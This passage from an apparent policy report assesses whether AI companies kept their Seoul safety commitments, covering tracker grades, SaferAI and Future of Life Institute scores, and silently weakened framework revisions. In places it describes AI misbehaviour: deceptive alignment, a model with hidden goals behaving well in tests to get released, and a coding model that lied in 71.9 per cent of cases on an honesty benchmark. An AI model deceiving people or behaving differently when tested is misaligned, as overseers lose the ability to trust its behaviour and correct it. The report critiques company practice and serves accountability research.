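Cohere and Naver are the most likely members of the middle group, because neither set capability thresholds. But the whole table is an inference from matching totals. The placements of IBM and Samsung are the least certain, since both had published something and could have received partial credit from the tracker. The six companies with an F are probably the six in the bottom row, though this is also unconfirmed.

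Meta's place among the ten is debatable. Its framework had thresholds and a promise to stop development, which is more than Google's had. Johnston had criticised Meta for promising security only as far as was "commercially practicable", and that may be why Meta did not get the full verdict. If so, and if Google was among the six, the tracker applied a stricter standard to Meta than to Google, even though Google's condition about competitors was broader.

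### Fulfilled, but vague

The Midas Project found the risk thresholds "vague and non-comprehensive" at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but still counted six companies as having fulfilled every component. Both findings can be true because the Seoul text firmly requires companies to set thresholds but is much less strict about how good they must be.

A company could publish a framework with a threshold for biological weapons, list its safeguards and promise to stop if they fail, and it would have done each thing it undertook to do. If its threshold is a model that gives "meaningful" help to a novice, outsiders can't tell when a model has reached it, but the text says only that assessing a breach "should be possible". A reviewer who checks whether each component is present would count the threshold, while one who grades quality would mark the company down. This would explain why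 the best company in the group earned no more than a B-.

The criticism of the thresholds was fair, since no framework in force that month fully passed the outsider test. Anthropic's, for example, had no threshold for cyberattacks. The tally of six is more open to dispute and may be too high. Only Microsoft and OpenAI clearly gave what paragraph IV required, going by the wording of the promise to stop development. A reviewer who insisted on that paragraph would have passed fewer than six companies, though one who read the wording about evolving approaches as permission to add conditions could have passed more.

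The release also credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous models and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Johnston called the Seoul commitments themselves "an extraordinary step forward".

### Johnston's own conclusion

Johnston warned readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take". The warning is sensible, because a letter grade combines many judgements about wording and the Midas Project exists to press companies on these matters. It applies less to the simplest part of the tracker, since anyone can check whether Mistral published a framework.

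Johnston himself concluded that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. He tested the frameworks against two common arguments for having them. The first is that companies will compete to be the safest because that attracts talented staff and public trust, but he saw little urgency or rigour in what they had published. The second is that voluntary frameworks let companies try out different practices, and governments later turn the best ones into law. He objected that the policies differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

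This last objection goes a little too far. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline and Microsoft a moving one, and a regulator could learn from comparing the two methods. But the comparison also needs results, and in February 2025 only Anthropic had published a review of a full year under its own policy.

He hoped the tracker would show the public that some voluntary frameworks are more credible than others, and planned to keep it up to date.

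### Other verdicts from the same period

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, gave a more favourable account. Its *France's AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that many of the companies had complied with their commitments. The report didn't list those companies or give a standard for compliance, so it doesn't really contradict the tracker. Six of the sixteen companies, or ten with partial credit, could reasonably count as "many".

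METR did not grade the companies, and it notes on its index of frameworks that listing the documents "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance". It hoped that collecting them in one place would lead to comparison and critique, and it links to an article in which the Federation of American Scientists criticizes the frameworks for underspecified thresholds. METR had also advised companies on their frameworks, so grading them would have been awkward.

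An index like this is easier to verify than a scorecard, but people can read too much into it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* relies partly on it to state that eight of the twenty signatories "failed to honor their commitment". That is fair to the eight, but the other twelve did not necessarily honour theirs. By the tracker's stricter standard, at least Meta and xAI had published a framework and still fallen short.

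The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, repeated the tracker's figures of six, four and six in its 2025 governance report and took them as a sign of "uneven corporate engagement". The report cites only the tracker for these figures, so it is not an independent count. It omits Johnston's warning, but it repeats only the verdicts on fulfilment, not the grades he was most cautious about. It dates the tracker to after the deadline, which fits the press release better than the launch on 10 February.

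### What the governments checked

In May 2024, the British government told Parliament that leading developers "will now publish safety frameworks" before the French summit, in a ministerial statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate*. There is no known ministerial statement from February 2025 reporting which companies had done so.

Companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks before the deadline, at a November 2024 conference held by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In a January 2025 GovAI article, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues called the conference a checkpoint and wanted the Paris summit to continue the work. They proposed making the summits the main international forum for tracking the commitments, with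 companies reporting to the participants on their frameworks. This would have put companies under regular public scrutiny without a new law or institution. They also thought that securing the existing promises might matter more than adding to them, because demanding too much too soon could drive participants away.

According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the Paris summit, and they showed new products instead. President Emmanuel Macron wanted the event to convey optimism about AI, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment.

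The Paris summit's final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, mentions the commitments in half a sentence. The signatories commend the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They do not say which companies had delivered or that the deadline had just expired. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article on the news site Transformer, says that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely". That is slightly unfair, because the statement does mention them, but the article is right that the summit did nothing with them.

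France and South Korea signed the statement, but the UK and the United States did not. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a fellow member of the House of Lords, said the UK agreed with much of the statement and gave its lack of practical clarity on global governance as a reason for not signing. Ministers did not describe the refusal as a protest about the missing review.

The British record after the summit is the most informative, because members of Parliament kept asking questions. The update log on the government's page about the commitments records no assessment of delivery. In June 2025 a member asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance. Clark (2025) replied on 2 July, in a written answer titled *Google*, with the same general statement the government gave about all the signatories, and welcomed Google's recent framework and its plans to publish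 safety cases.

Another question was about what assessment the minister had made of Google's compliance in relation to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made it harder to answer in general terms. On 7 July Clark still gave almost the same reply and did not say whether Google had complied.

The next public accusation came in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on 29 August that 60 parliamentarians had signed the letter, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK's institute was among the outside testers of its models.

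Both sides had an arguable case. Under paragraph VII, companies must give the public information about how they implement the commitments, but the paragraph sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. The two governments that announced the text could have helped by explaining what they understood the companies to have promised, but neither is known to have done so.

The governments' silence about which of the twenty companies had published a document is hard to justify, since confirming that would have revealed nothing confidential. They may have had good reasons to keep quiet about the details of unreleased models. The British institute depends on companies' cooperation to test models before release, and a public reprimand could put that at risk. Officials may also have learned more in private discussions than any published scorecard contains.

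Because of the silence, companies that missed the deadline faced no official consequence, not even an official record that they had missed it. The companies had already received credit for the promise when two governments announced it as a historic first. Jimmy Pham, a program manager at the Midas Project, saw this problem at the time. The group quotes him as calling on governments and civil society to make sure companies don't benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring "while failing to follow through on them".

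The British government told Parliament in January 2025 that its planned binding rules would build on the commitments made at Seoul and Bletchley. A public record of which promises companies had kept would have been an obvious starting point. The House of Commons science committee was still asking in a September 2026 letter how confident ministers were that developers were testing their models rigorously enough before release. The letter was published after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

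## What the scored reviews of 2025 and 2026 found

Two organisations later scored the frameworks in far more detail than the Midas Project had in February 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, gave the best of the twelve published frameworks 34 per cent, and the median score was 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, which grades fewer companies on a wider range of practices, gave no framework more than a B-. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

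Neither organisation checked the frameworks against the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, so their scores don't prove that a company kept or broke its promise.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI based its first ratings, released in October 2024, on everything a company had published, including research papers. It later rated only the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered results from July 2025 and reported that even companies that promote their attention to safety, such as Anthropic, were far from having strong risk management.

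The full study is by Stelling and colleagues. Its versions differ slightly, and the figures here come from the latest, from 2026. The scores apply to the frameworks as they stood later in 2025, not at the February deadline. For Anthropic that means version 2.2, from May, and for xAI the final version that replaced its draft in August. The study leaves out signatories that had no framework.

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

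- *Risk identification* covers whether the company lists the known dangers, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk the company accepts, and whether it turns that into thresholds for capabilities and for safeguards.
- *Risk treatment* covers the mitigations, the evidence that they work and the monitoring of models over time.
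- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company discloses.

Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments. Risk analysis corresponds roughly to paragraph II and to paragraph IV's promise to stop, risk treatment to paragraph III, and governance to paragraphs VI to VIII. Risk identification goes well beyond anything the companies signed.

For each criterion, a framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the company doesn't mention the subject, 25 means partial coverage, 50 means moderate coverage, and 100 means nobody could reasonably ask for more. The steps are smaller at both ends because distinguishing a passing mention from none takes more precision. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

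One researcher drafted the scores for three of the dimensions and another drafted those for governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency across companies. The researchers reviewed over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation, which they published with the passages they relied on so that readers can check the basis for each score.

### One criterion, step by step

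The criterion on halting most closely matches paragraph IV. For full marks, a company must commit to pausing development, deployment or both whenever it can't show that its safeguards are sufficient. It must also describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

The scorers found several promises in Amazon's framework not to deploy a dangerous model without appropriate safeguards. They found no promise to pause development, and they couldn't tell whether "deploy" included use inside the company. They gave Amazon 25 per cent.

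This criterion makes up 20 per cent of a group of criteria about putting a risk tolerance into practice. The group makes up 65 per cent of its dimension, and the dimension makes up 25 per cent of the total. Halting therefore accounts for 3.25 points out of 100 (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325). Amazon earned about 0.8 of those points, and a perfect score on this criterion would have raised its overall score from 18 to only about 20 per cent.

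The strongest commitment in the Seoul text therefore barely affects SaferAI's ranking. That is defensible in a general study of risk management, but it makes the overall score a poor measure of whether a company kept its promises. The scores for individual criteria are more useful for that.

### The results

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
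|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
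| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **16%** | **17%** | **21%** | **20%** | **18%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **47%** | **39%** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** |

No company reached 50 per cent in any dimension, but even companies with low totals did well on some individual criteria. Cohere came last overall but scored highest, at 75 per cent, for prioritising the most severe and probable risks. Naver came second to last but scored 90 per cent for its testing schedule, under which it evaluates its models every three months or whenever performance has grown sixfold. Amazon scored 74 per cent for protecting its models against theft because it describes its security over several pages, including the encryption standard. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 per cent on that criterion, and xAI and Naver scored zero.

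The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 100 per cent for how often models are tested, like Anthropic (OpenAI scores 0), and 90 per cent for oversight by a board committee, like OpenAI (Anthropic scores 25). Stelling and colleagues took the best score on each of the 65 criteria, applied the weights and got 54 per cent, three times the median.

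The ceiling is the study's most useful number because it is based on what companies have already put in writing rather than on an ideal. It is highest for governance, at 75 per cent, and lowest for risk analysis, at 39 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have used governance measures such as risk committees and auditors for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies may fall short on governance because they haven't adopted known methods, while the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

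The number might understate how hard the imaginary framework would be to write. Sixteen of the 65 best scores belong to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies may have found ambitious promises easier to make, because a developer of weaker models is less likely to have to act on them soon. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility, and also doubt whether every practice would work at another company.

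### Thresholds and the duty to halt

Every company scored below 25 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, with 22 per cent. It received 75 per cent for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. It received only 10 per cent for attaching probabilities, because it said it hoped the science of quantifying risk would improve, and nothing for combining a numerical severity with a probability. Those three marks average 28 per cent, but a zero for the process by which Meta chose its tolerance lowered its score to 22.

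None of the twelve companies stated the risk it accepts as both a severity and a probability. OpenAI's revised framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give the probability of such harm that OpenAI would tolerate. Google scored 4 per cent for its risk tolerance. It refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term. It also sets no criteria for acceptable risk from models that might undermine human control, because it considers its thresholds for them exploratory.

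The scores for outside input are just as poor. Eleven companies got 0 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept, and Google got 10 per cent. This isn't quite the same as the input from trusted actors that the Seoul text calls for, since a company could consult an expert without consulting a regulator, but it is still striking that there is so little evidence of consultation.

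Numerical thresholds for capabilities were rare. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic got the highest mark, 25 per cent, and the other eight companies got 10 per cent or less. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can produce an improvement equal to a generation of models in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Amazon got the same mark with a less specific threshold. It plans to measure "material uplift" in controlled trials, which would produce a number, but doesn't specify how large that number has to be.

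Companies were vaguer still about how good their safeguards must be. None scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical targets, such as a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model into answering a dangerous request may succeed. Without such a target, outsiders can't tell when a promised safeguard is too weak. No company scored above 50 per cent for explaining why its safeguards would keep risk below its tolerance, which is close to the commitment in paragraph III.

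SaferAI gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI the highest score for halting, 50 per cent. Microsoft, Amazon, G42, NVIDIA and Magic got 25 per cent, Google and Naver 10 per cent, and Cohere 0. By SaferAI's standard, most companies therefore lacked a clear and binding duty to halt.

Two of these scores are hard to reconcile with the wording of the frameworks. Microsoft's promise to pause is the closest match to paragraph IV, but SaferAI marked it down for being vague about when the pause would begin. The criticism is fair, but it applies to most of the others too. xAI got twice Microsoft's score for writing that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are material and unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues call this heavily hedged, and under their own rule about discretionary language it should probably have scored lower.

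### Gaps beyond the Seoul text

Some of the lowest scores concern things the companies never promised in Seoul. No company scored more than 10 per cent for looking for kinds of danger that nobody has described yet. Most track two to four known kinds and give little reason for leaving out others, though Cohere says it ignores autonomous models and radiological and nuclear weapons because research on these threats is immature.

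Measures against losing control of a model had a median score of 6 per cent, the lowest in risk treatment. Google writes that it is researching approaches, and Anthropic writes that it will develop a case for safety, but neither says when its methods must be ready. Leaving this open may be honest, since nobody has solved the problem.

All twelve companies scored 0 on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Such a promise would take few resources and no scientific advance. Independent checks inside the companies were also scarce. Only Anthropic had an executive whose main job was clearly to oversee risk, and seven companies did not mention internal auditors for AI risk.

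Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI compares a field only a few years old with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept this, calling their criteria aspirational and writing that low scores may be natural at this stage. But the peer ceiling shows that companies could do much better by adopting practices that other companies already use.

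Missing probabilities explain very little of the poor results, though it may seem unfair to mark companies down for leaving out figures that nobody can yet estimate well. The two criteria on probabilities are together worth only about 4.7 points. Without them, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, Anthropic's score would rise from 34 to about 36 per cent and the median from 18 to about 19.

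A more serious limitation is that SaferAI scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that writes well. As an example of the gap between documents and conduct, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety report despite having committed to share its test results. They defend their method by arguing that a framework is a formal commitment for the future, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. They also wanted to avoid rewarding large companies for publishing more.

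The study reads company documents and mostly records whether a commitment is present. A company could define a precise threshold, set it so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time, and still score well. Stelling and colleagues admit that they can't detect this without internal documents and test data.

The scores also depend on judgement, particularly about the line between "partially" and "moderately". The reviewers went over the scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the results more consistent but hides how far they differed at first. Moving Google from 10 to 50 per cent on halting would add 1.3 points to its total and put it ahead of Meta. Gaps of one or two points, including the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, are therefore too small to be meaningful. A great many judgements would have to change to close the gap between those two and the companies at the bottom.

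The study is not entirely consistent either. It says Google stands out for the number of named councils involved in its decisions, but its list of revisions shows that Google had removed those names from the version the study scored.

G42's third place raises a different concern, possible bias, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this each time they discuss the ranking. But many of G42's best marks are for things that are easy to check, such as annual external audits and a governance board whose members it lists by position. The scorers also gave G42 only 25 per cent for internal audits, because it had promised to check compliance with its policy but not whether the policy was working.

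Still, a company that takes advice from SaferAI will probably write the sort of framework that SaferAI likes, even if every score is fair. The conflict of interest mainly affects G42's position. Leaving G42 out would not change the median or the order of the other eleven companies, and would lower the peer ceiling by only one or two points.

Vague, flexible wording does limited harm if a framework mainly helps a company learn, but it is a serious defect if outsiders are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better suited to learning. The Seoul commitments allowed for learning, but the companies also promised accountability and public transparency, so they can't fully excuse the vagueness on the grounds that the field is young.

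### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers much more than frameworks. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including the harm their products already cause and how well they protect whistleblowers. All but Alibaba and DeepSeek signed in Seoul.

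The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so although outsiders can read some of the reviewers' comments, they can't trace a grade to its reasons as they can with SaferAI's scores.

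| Signatory | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google | C | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D | F | D | 16% |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No framework |

In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta and xAI with meaningful progress towards structured frameworks. It noted that only Meta based its thresholds on outcomes, but thought Meta set the trigger for mitigation too high. xAI had numerical thresholds but didn't specify what would follow if a model crossed one. In July 2026, reviewers made the same complaint about xAI and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

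The July reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, several tiers of risk and outside reviews. Its B- matches the grade the Midas Project gave the company in February 2025. For the group as a whole, the reviewers repeated two of SaferAI's main criticisms, that thresholds rarely include numbers and that it is often unclear who has the authority to stop a model. At Google, the institute couldn't tell which body could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives.

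The index penalises a missing framework only lightly, as Z.ai's grade shows. The company has no framework, but reviewers gave it some credit for a dedicated safety team, and its grade was only one step below that of xAI, which has published one. Companies without a framework could also gain a little credit for having signed safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed such pledges as generic. Giving credit for signing is backwards as a measure of delivery, because the companies that signed had promised to produce a framework.

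One of the index's indicators measures whether companies kept their Seoul pledge to develop frameworks. It is one of ten in the domain on information sharing, and it has no separate grade because reviewers grade whole domains. Companies also get credit in that domain for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. No company promised in Seoul to support that call. The domain grade is therefore a poor measure of whether companies kept their Seoul pledge.

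Mistral came last. Its complaint about the treatment of open-source work is justified for one indicator, which measures whether a company can stop people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Developers that release weights are at a clear disadvantage here, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this on their own computer. But openness doesn't explain Mistral's F for its safety framework, because Mistral hasn't published one.

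### Why the rankings differ

The two rankings differ most visibly on Google and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, while the Future of Life Institute gives Google the better grade, overall and for its framework. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, puts Google much further ahead, at 20 per cent to Meta's 5.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus. Meta commits more explicitly to working out how a catastrophe could happen and to monitoring models after release, whereas Google often writes that it "may" do something. Other scorecards also count safety research and detailed reports on new models, where Google does better.

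This explains the overall grades but only partly explains the grades on frameworks. For frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had supplied, but its reviewers still preferred Google to Meta. They could set their own weights, and they valued Google's scheme for matching dangerous capabilities to levels of security. They praised Meta's analysis of threats but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They were also grading a year later, after companies had revised their frameworks. SaferAI had separated the two companies by a single point, so any of these differences could have reversed their order.

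The two reviews also aren't fully independent, because they share evidence. Their agreement that thresholds lack numbers is therefore weaker support for that finding than if two teams had gathered their evidence separately. But the reviewers did their own scoring, and anyone can confirm this finding by reading the frameworks.

How good a framework looks depends heavily on the standard reviewers use. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34 per cent because it lacked most of what SaferAI would like to see. The panel gave it a B-, mostly because its experts thought the framework fairly good for a company in this field. The reviewers also read different versions, which may explain part of the gap. Neither score measures how much of its Seoul promise Anthropic delivered.

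### Evidence on compliance

Both reviews provide much less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. SaferAI didn't try to assess this. The Future of Life Institute looked at some conduct, such as which tests companies had run, but it relied mainly on the companies' own disclosures and had to assume they were truthful.

International experts review the science of AI safety for governments in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Its November 2025 update cites one study, which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. Companies did best at labelling AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst at securing their model weights.

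Those were not the Seoul commitments, but the result is still concerning because paragraph III of the Seoul text includes security for unreleased weights. The result may also reflect what outsiders can observe, since anyone can examine a watermark, but companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in full. The Future of Life Institute does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it.

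## What happened to the frameworks after the deadline

By September 2026, seven of the twelve companies with a safety framework had revised it. Those seven weakened or removed far more of their existing commitments than they strengthened, though they also added many new ones. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it couldn't keep a model's risk acceptable. Meanwhile, California legally required the largest developers to publish a framework, and the European Union asked companies that signed its code of practice to submit one to a regulator.

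### xAI's late final version

xAI (2025) wrote in its draft framework that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". The earliest known copy has the date 10 February 2025, so the update was due by about 10 May. Two months after that, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still listed improving the "current draft" among its recommendations for xAI. xAI (2025) published the final version on 20 August, three months late by its own timetable and six months after the Paris summit.

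The final version was better in one respect. It covered models that people were already using, whereas the draft had applied only to models that xAI had not begun to develop. But xAI removed the table of benchmark thresholds. It still tests its models on most of the same biology and cybersecurity benchmarks, but it no longer names a score on them that a model must not exceed. Instead, it set two limits for releasing a model:

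- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with the organisation SecureBio.
- It must lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) calls the missing thresholds the biggest difference between the two texts. xAI had only ever filled the table with examples, though, so the loss was smaller than it sounds. AI Lab Watch also concedes that xAI no longer needed capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, since it relied on safeguards there rather than on its models being incapable. The change matters more for cyberattacks, where Grok 4 scored well above the draft's example thresholds and xAI didn't say what score would now indicate danger. It pointed to outside tests in which its models remained below the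 level of a human professional.

The limit on lying does little to prevent loss of control. In one item from the MASK test, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes here but no when asked neutrally. AI Lab Watch objects that the test measures whether a model will give the answer that suits its instructions, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with hidden goals could also behave well in the test so that it gets released.

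xAI exceeded even this limit about a week after publishing it. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), a newsletter article from the Midas Project, it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 that had lied in 71.9 per cent of cases. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The framework has no such exemption, but xAI had reserved the right to let the benefits of a particular type of release outweigh a bad benchmark result. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

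This is probably the clearest known case of a signatory releasing a model that exceeded a limit in its own framework. Outsiders could spot it only because xAI had set a numerical limit and disclosed the model's score.

xAI softened other promises in the August text. In the draft, it said it "would" shut down a system if running it would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe; now it "may". It also dropped a promise to have outside experts attack its safeguards.

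On 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a renamed version and declared that it complied with that law. The limit on lying remained until June 2026, when xAI (2026) replaced its numerical limits with a general requirement that it proceed with development or release only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This is closer to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments than anything xAI had written before. But outsiders can no longer catch a case like Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI doesn't specify the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

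### Silent changes

xAI published no explanation of what it had changed in any of these revisions. Zhu set out to measure how often readers can learn about such changes from the companies themselves, and collected every public version of the twelve frameworks along with each company's own account of its revisions.

Zhu also dates the frameworks whose timing was in doubt: Amazon's to 9 February 2025, xAI's draft to 10 February, Cohere's to 11 February and NVIDIA's to 17 February. If these dates are right, ten of the twenty signatories had published by the day the Paris summit opened, while Cohere missed the deadline by a day and NVIDIA by a week.

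For the main analysis, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may" counts as well as "we must". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of the change. Three cases illustrate the possible answers:

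- *Announced.* Meta wrote in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- *Partly announced.* Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework. Readers have to compare the two texts to discover that a review every six months had become a review every twelve.
- *Silent.* OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The new version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

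Eight of the twelve pairs came with a company account, and those eight contain 392 material changes. Companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118 entirely. On Zhu's strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 252 changes (64 per cent) were silent. On the lenient reading, only the 118 (30 per cent) were.

The table shows the revisions that Zhu traced from April 2025 onwards. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

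| Revision | Date | Weakened | Strengthened | New | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI, final version | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google, version 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, renamed version | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| Microsoft, second version | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
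| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, version 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google, version 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, third version | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Naver, version 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened 230 of them, or 75 per cent. One pair, Anthropic's October 2024 revision, predates the deadline. Without it, the figure is 73 per cent.

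The 75 per cent excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as gains, gains outnumber losses by roughly 250 to 230. But a simple count is a poor guide to the overall effect, because it gives a promise to stop development the same weight as a promise to hold an annual review.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, so companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but tended to be vaguer about the weakenings. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may just describe the new features they worked on.

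The study has a serious limitation, which Zhu acknowledges. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding and most of the later checks. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on which changes companies had announced was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion.

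Most of those disagreements were over whether to choose "announced" or "partly announced". On the sample, the other models' labels gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58. During the study, a review of the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. Both rates are best read as rough estimates. The finding that most changed commitments became weaker is more reliable, because coders agreed much more on the direction of a change.

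Anthropic's model coded Anthropic's own framework, which is awkward because that framework accounts for more of the changes than any other. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since excluding Anthropic would lower the share of weakened commitments to 67 per cent.

The silent changes matter because the companies promised in Seoul to publish updates, with reasons, when they changed their approach. xAI published its new texts but gave no reasons. Meta went further in March 2025 by replacing its framework with an altered file that had the same version number, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the most capable existing ones. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled its rivals.

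### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, with the exception in the footnote about reckless competitors. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

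Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations to the industry for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For its own model, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, examine how the model behaves and publish the findings. Its much more demanding recommendation to the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by leading states, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. If Anthropic built such a model and couldn't make that argument, its policy would not in general require it to stop.

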